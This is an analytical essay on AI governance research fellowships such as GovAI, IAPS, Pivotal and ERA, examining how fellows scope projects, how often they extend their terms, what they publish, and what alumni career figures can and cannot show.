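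The fellow spent the first three weeks writing out subquestions and outlines, reading papers the mentor had suggested, and sending experts a document that took 15 to 20 minutes to read. The fellow and mentor discussed the experts' comments in weekly meetings, and the question gradually became more definite. In the next three weeks the fellow wrote first drafts and circulated them while they were still rough. Other fellows commented too, and those who weren't lawyers could point out where they couldn't follow the explanation of liability law. The fellow spent almost all of the last three weeks finishing the paper.

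Narrowing the question therefore took a third of the term, even though this fellow knew the law and had already chosen the subject. GovAI's schedule allows a sixth of the term, or about two weeks. A newcomer to a subject will probably need more time than that, or need to do some of the scoping before the term begins.

To finish the paper, the fellow applied for few jobs during the term and neglected a blog started during the fellowship. The fellow had expected to be a stronger candidate with a completed paper, but later decided that putting off applications had been a mistake. The fellow recalls that most of the others finished their projects after the term, and now tells newcomers not to feel pressured to complete everything. This recollection isn't based on a count, but the programmes' figures on extensions make it believable.

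### Extensions

More than half of the fellows in the last IAPS cohort extended their fellowships by 4 to 12 weeks, which would bring a twelve-week term to between 16 and 24 weeks. If that was the 2026 cohort, at least 15 fellows extended, since IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28.

Pivotal offers much longer extensions, of up to six months after a nine-week term. According to its recruitment post *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* (2025), about 70 per cent of recent fellows continued. But a notice from the same recruitment round, Harvard FAS Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow* (2025), gives 70 per cent as the share of extension applicants who continued. On the second figure, if 20 fellows in a cohort of 25 applied, only 14 would have continued, or 56 per cent of the cohort. The following spring, Häberli, Tilman and colleagues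 reported in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (2026) that Pivotal had accepted about 90 per cent of extension applications in its last cohort.

Some fellows surely ran late, but a fellow can also get an extension because the work went well, so these figures don't measure how many ran late. If IAPS fellows underestimated as badly as the thesis students, a project planned for twelve weeks would take nearly twenty, which is well within the range IAPS gives. Pivotal, however, reserves extensions for "strong projects", and someone who finishes a good paper in week nine may use the extra months to turn it into a policy brief or begin a follow-up. The 90 per cent acceptance rate suggests that the standard isn't very demanding, although fellows with weak projects may not apply.

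An extension can also give fellows an income while they look for work. Many are changing careers, and hiring rarely lines up with the end of a programme. IAPS offers separate financial support for career transitions in select cases, so it expects some fellows to have a gap between the fellowship and a job. One person could easily extend for all of these reasons at once, and the published percentages don't separate them.

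Fellows often keep working on a project after a term of about ten weeks ends. Pivotal seems to have reached the same conclusion, as its newest call, posted by tobias h, offers fifteen weeks from 18 January, two-thirds more than before. IAPS has shortened its term from fourteen weeks in 2024 to twelve, with the option of an extension. The extension suits fellows who are free to stay. A fellow who has to return to a job in week thirteen is competing with colleagues who may have twice as long, and so needs a smaller question.

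### What IAPS's first cohort produced

IAPS has published a short account of what each of its twelve 2024 fellows did. The table sorts the fellows by output and lists each one once, under the most definite output that IAPS names.

| Output named | Fellows | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Article or paper | 2 | Industry self-regulation modelled on the electricity sector (Christopher Covino); the value to US chip firms of governance mechanisms built into chips (Tao Burga) |
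| Contribution to a live process | 3 | The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (Amin Oueslati, Jonathan Schmidt); a civil society consultation before the Paris AI Action Summit (Tereza Zoumpalova) |
| Work with no publication named | 7 | Institutes for AI safety (Sumaya Nur Adan); early access to AI for cyber defenders (Jamie Bernardi); federal procurement (Christian Chung); monitoring of AI treaties (Romeo Dean, with Chung); safeguards for AI agents (Rida Fayyaz); audits of AI use (Vinay Hiremath); confidence-building measures between states (Ulysse Richard) |

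The categories overlap. Covino also belongs in the middle row for drafting recommendations on a Senate bill and on guidance from the US standards agency NIST, and recommendations for an advisory board at the Department of Homeland Security. Burga wrote a literature review as well as the paper.

Only two of the twelve fellows have a named article or paper from the term. The three who worked on live processes may have done just as well. All three worked with The Future Society, a think tank, which hired them afterwards. Much of the scoping for their projects was already done, because a drafting process or a summit has its own documents, participants and dates. Schmidt, for example, concentrated on what the drafts of the EU code required companies to monitor after releasing a model. The Future Society may have taken on fellows it already hoped to employ, so the jobs don't prove that this kind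 of project leads to work more often than a paper does.

The largest group is harder to interpret because a fellow's work may have appeared later or in a project led by someone else. Two of the seven can be traced further.

Adan's entry mentions a project on the goals, format and challenges of the international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test and study advanced AI. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) discussed which work the network should prioritize. They wrote for a meeting of its members in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, which they described as upcoming, so the commentary came out within six weeks of the fellowship's end on 11 October.

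What the network should prioritise is a broad question, but it was very decision-relevant because a small group of officials was about to meet and discuss it. The fixed date probably helped the authors stop. The format probably helped too, because a commentary can offer suggestions on a broad question without settling it. Adan and colleagues also shared the work among three people.

Fayyaz's project took longer to reach the public. During the fellowship, Fayyaz studied AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little human instruction, and drew up a taxonomy of safeguards for them. Fayyaz then co-wrote IAPS's *AI Agent Governance*, a guide to the whole field that includes a new framework for classifying possible solutions. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, dates the guide to 17 April 2025, about six months after the term.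 The guide's link to the fellowship is an inference from its subject and authorship, but a taxonomy of safeguards would fit into such a framework.

A fellow who had insisted on completing the guide by October would have failed. The taxonomy was much more manageable, and others could build on it. More than a year later, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) included the guide in a short list of reputable guidance for organisations that use agents, alongside documents from Singapore's government and the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries. We can tell from such citations that people found the guide useful to refer to, but not whether it changed anyone's decisions.

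According to IAPS, Covino published the article on self-regulation during the fellowship. The delays for Covino, Adan and Fayyaz therefore range from zero to about half a year. The typical delay across all fellows must be longer, because projects that fellows abandoned or are still revising have no publication date and can't be included in the comparison.

### Narrow and broad titles at ERA

ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists every fellow's project title, whether or not the work was published. It has twelve projects under AI governance, all from the eight-week term. Titles are an imperfect guide to the questions behind them, but they allow a rough sorting by whether they name a particular law, technology, institution or product that would limit the work.

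Five of the twelve do:

- expanding qui tam law, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf and share the proceeds, to improve the enforcement of export controls
- an overview of China's efforts to develop its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips
- an index of which jobs AI could automate, based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines
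- matching the verification tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency to problems in AI governance
- the division of work between the EU's AI Office and national authorities under the AI Act

The qui tam project follows the usual advice most closely. The statutes are public, the policy change is specific, and legislators would clearly have to make it.

Another five titles are broad. They cover how terrorist groups use AI, the philosophical foundations of legal personhood for AI agents, China's institutional approaches to AI risk, the influence of American and Chinese perceptions of AI on policymaking, and the role of expert communities in negotiating international agreements. The remaining two each name a policy (mandatory structured access to advanced models, and reserve AI security staff for the US government) but don't show how much of it the fellow would design.

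So ERA evidently accepts projects with broad titles, even for an eight-week term. Some of these projects may have been narrower than their titles suggest. A project on terrorist groups, for example, could consist of a few interviews about a single group. The fellow on that project was also a postdoctoral researcher who already studied how armed groups operate, and the fellow working on China's institutions was a doctoral candidate with a degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Both could build on years of reading that a newcomer wouldn't have done. Prior experience helped with one of the narrower projects too, as the fellow who wrote the nuclear verification study had worked at the agency in question.

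The mix of projects was similar a year later, when the fellowship ran for ten weeks instead of eight. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists a definition of "harmful manipulation" for AI governance and a design for reporting AI incidents in British public services, alongside broader topics such as China's role in global AI governance and anticipatory governance for a rapid AI transition. The extra two weeks don't seem to have noticeably changed how ambitious fellows were.

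ERA's lists show what fellows attempted but don't include outcomes, so they can't show whether fellows with narrow titles finished more often. Anyone who wanted to test the usual advice could start by looking up all twelve projects from 2025 and asking the fellows what they had completed by the last day. Twelve people are too few for a firm conclusion, but several cohorts together might be enough.

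### GovAI's figures on careers

GovAI has published more about its alumni's careers than about their projects. It took 36 fellows in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The next year's report gives 81 fellows in its section on talent, which matches the 125 per cent growth GovAI also reports, but 74 in the director's note. The lower figure refers to the "full-time" programme, so part-time fellows might account for the gap, though GovAI doesn't explain it.

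About 60 per cent of alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary posts or other fields, which for GovAI include AI safety outside governance. The 60 per cent figure describes earlier, smaller cohorts and covers few if any of the 2025 fellows, because GovAI was writing at the start of 2026, before a year had passed for them.

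Sixty per cent is a high proportion for a programme that admits people new to the field, but it is weak evidence of how well fellows scoped their projects. It includes a fellow who left a broad project unfinished but impressed a supervisor and got a job, and excludes one who delivered an excellent memo and went back to a law firm.

GovAI also surveyed its alumni in 2024. The average respondent estimated that the fellowship had advanced their career by one year and increased their future impact by 50 per cent. For both estimates, respondents had to imagine what they would have done without the fellowship, and they were answering the organisation that paid for it and may still help them. Impact is even harder to estimate than career progress because most of it lies in the future and it has no agreed unit. The survey is decent evidence that alumni valued the experience, but the numbers deserve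 little weight.

Selection makes it hard to credit the programme with the results. GovAI received 670 applications in 2023, 9,700 in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. It had 81 places in 2025, about one for every 220 applications. The 2023 ratio was about one in 28, if the 2024 cohort was 50 per cent larger than the 2023 cohort, as GovAI reports. People selected from so many applicants would often have found good jobs and written good papers anyway. Pivotal is less selective, admitting about 3 per cent of applicants, but the same doubt applies.

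A fair test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. GovAI turns away enough strong applicants to make this possible, and it has already built a database of its alumni's careers, which it plans to use to improve its outreach, selection and career support. The database would be far more informative if GovAI also tracked some of the unsuccessful finalists. To learn about the choice of question in particular, GovAI would also need to record how broad each project was at the start and what the fellow had finished by the end.

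### Why finished work may not be public

Of these programmes, Pivotal comes closest to publishing a completion rate. *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* tells applicants that most fellows complete a research paper or report of 10 to 20 pages. It doesn't give a percentage or say when they finished, so the statement could be true even if most of them finished during an extension, as the fellow who wrote on liability law remembered. Häberli and colleagues add that fellows typically produce a paper or policy brief, though blog posts and other formats are also common.

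The emphasis on careers reflects the programmes' purpose. IAPS describes its fellowship as "a talent development program", so a fellow can succeed in it without publishing anything. A publication rate would also mislead, because it would leave out a private memo that changed an official's mind but include a blog post written in an afternoon.

Little of the work from one AI safety research fellowship with 20 participants had appeared, although the organisers judged that at least six to ten fellows had made interesting progress. The organisers explained that some fellows were still working on their projects and wanted to wait until the ideas were more mature, while some had submitted papers to academic venues and were waiting for a decision. Others had to consider whether publication might spread dangerous information. Some projects had always been meant to inform the mentor's own research,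 so nobody had planned a public output.

Most of these reasons apply to governance too. Covino's recommendations to a government board may never be published, and a report from a supervisor's workstream may come out a year after the fellow has left. The organisers still admitted that too little of the progress had become something other people could read during the term, and regarded this as the main thing to improve. A fellow whose work will stay private should at least keep a version that a future employer can see, or get the supervisor's permission to describe it.

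Programmes select the work they display. IAPS features four former fellows from several cohorts on its page for applicants, and would have no reason to include one whose project had collapsed partway through. Dave Banerjee wrote a report on protecting AI systems from tampering and secret loyalties, and is now a researcher at IAPS. The others are Adan, Severin Field and Yvette Bourcicot, who helped implement state AI safety laws and brought together senior people to work on verification.

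Experience also affects what fellows finish. *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024*, the organisers' review of a summer programme for interdisciplinary AI safety research, attributes more sophisticated and complete outputs to that year's fellows being more senior. A programme's list of publications can therefore improve because it admits more experienced people, even if fellows choose their questions the same way as before. Bourcicot came to IAPS after more than two decades in national security and technology policy, including a senior post in the US Army's civilian leadership. A recent graduate can't expect to convene the same people in twelve weeks.
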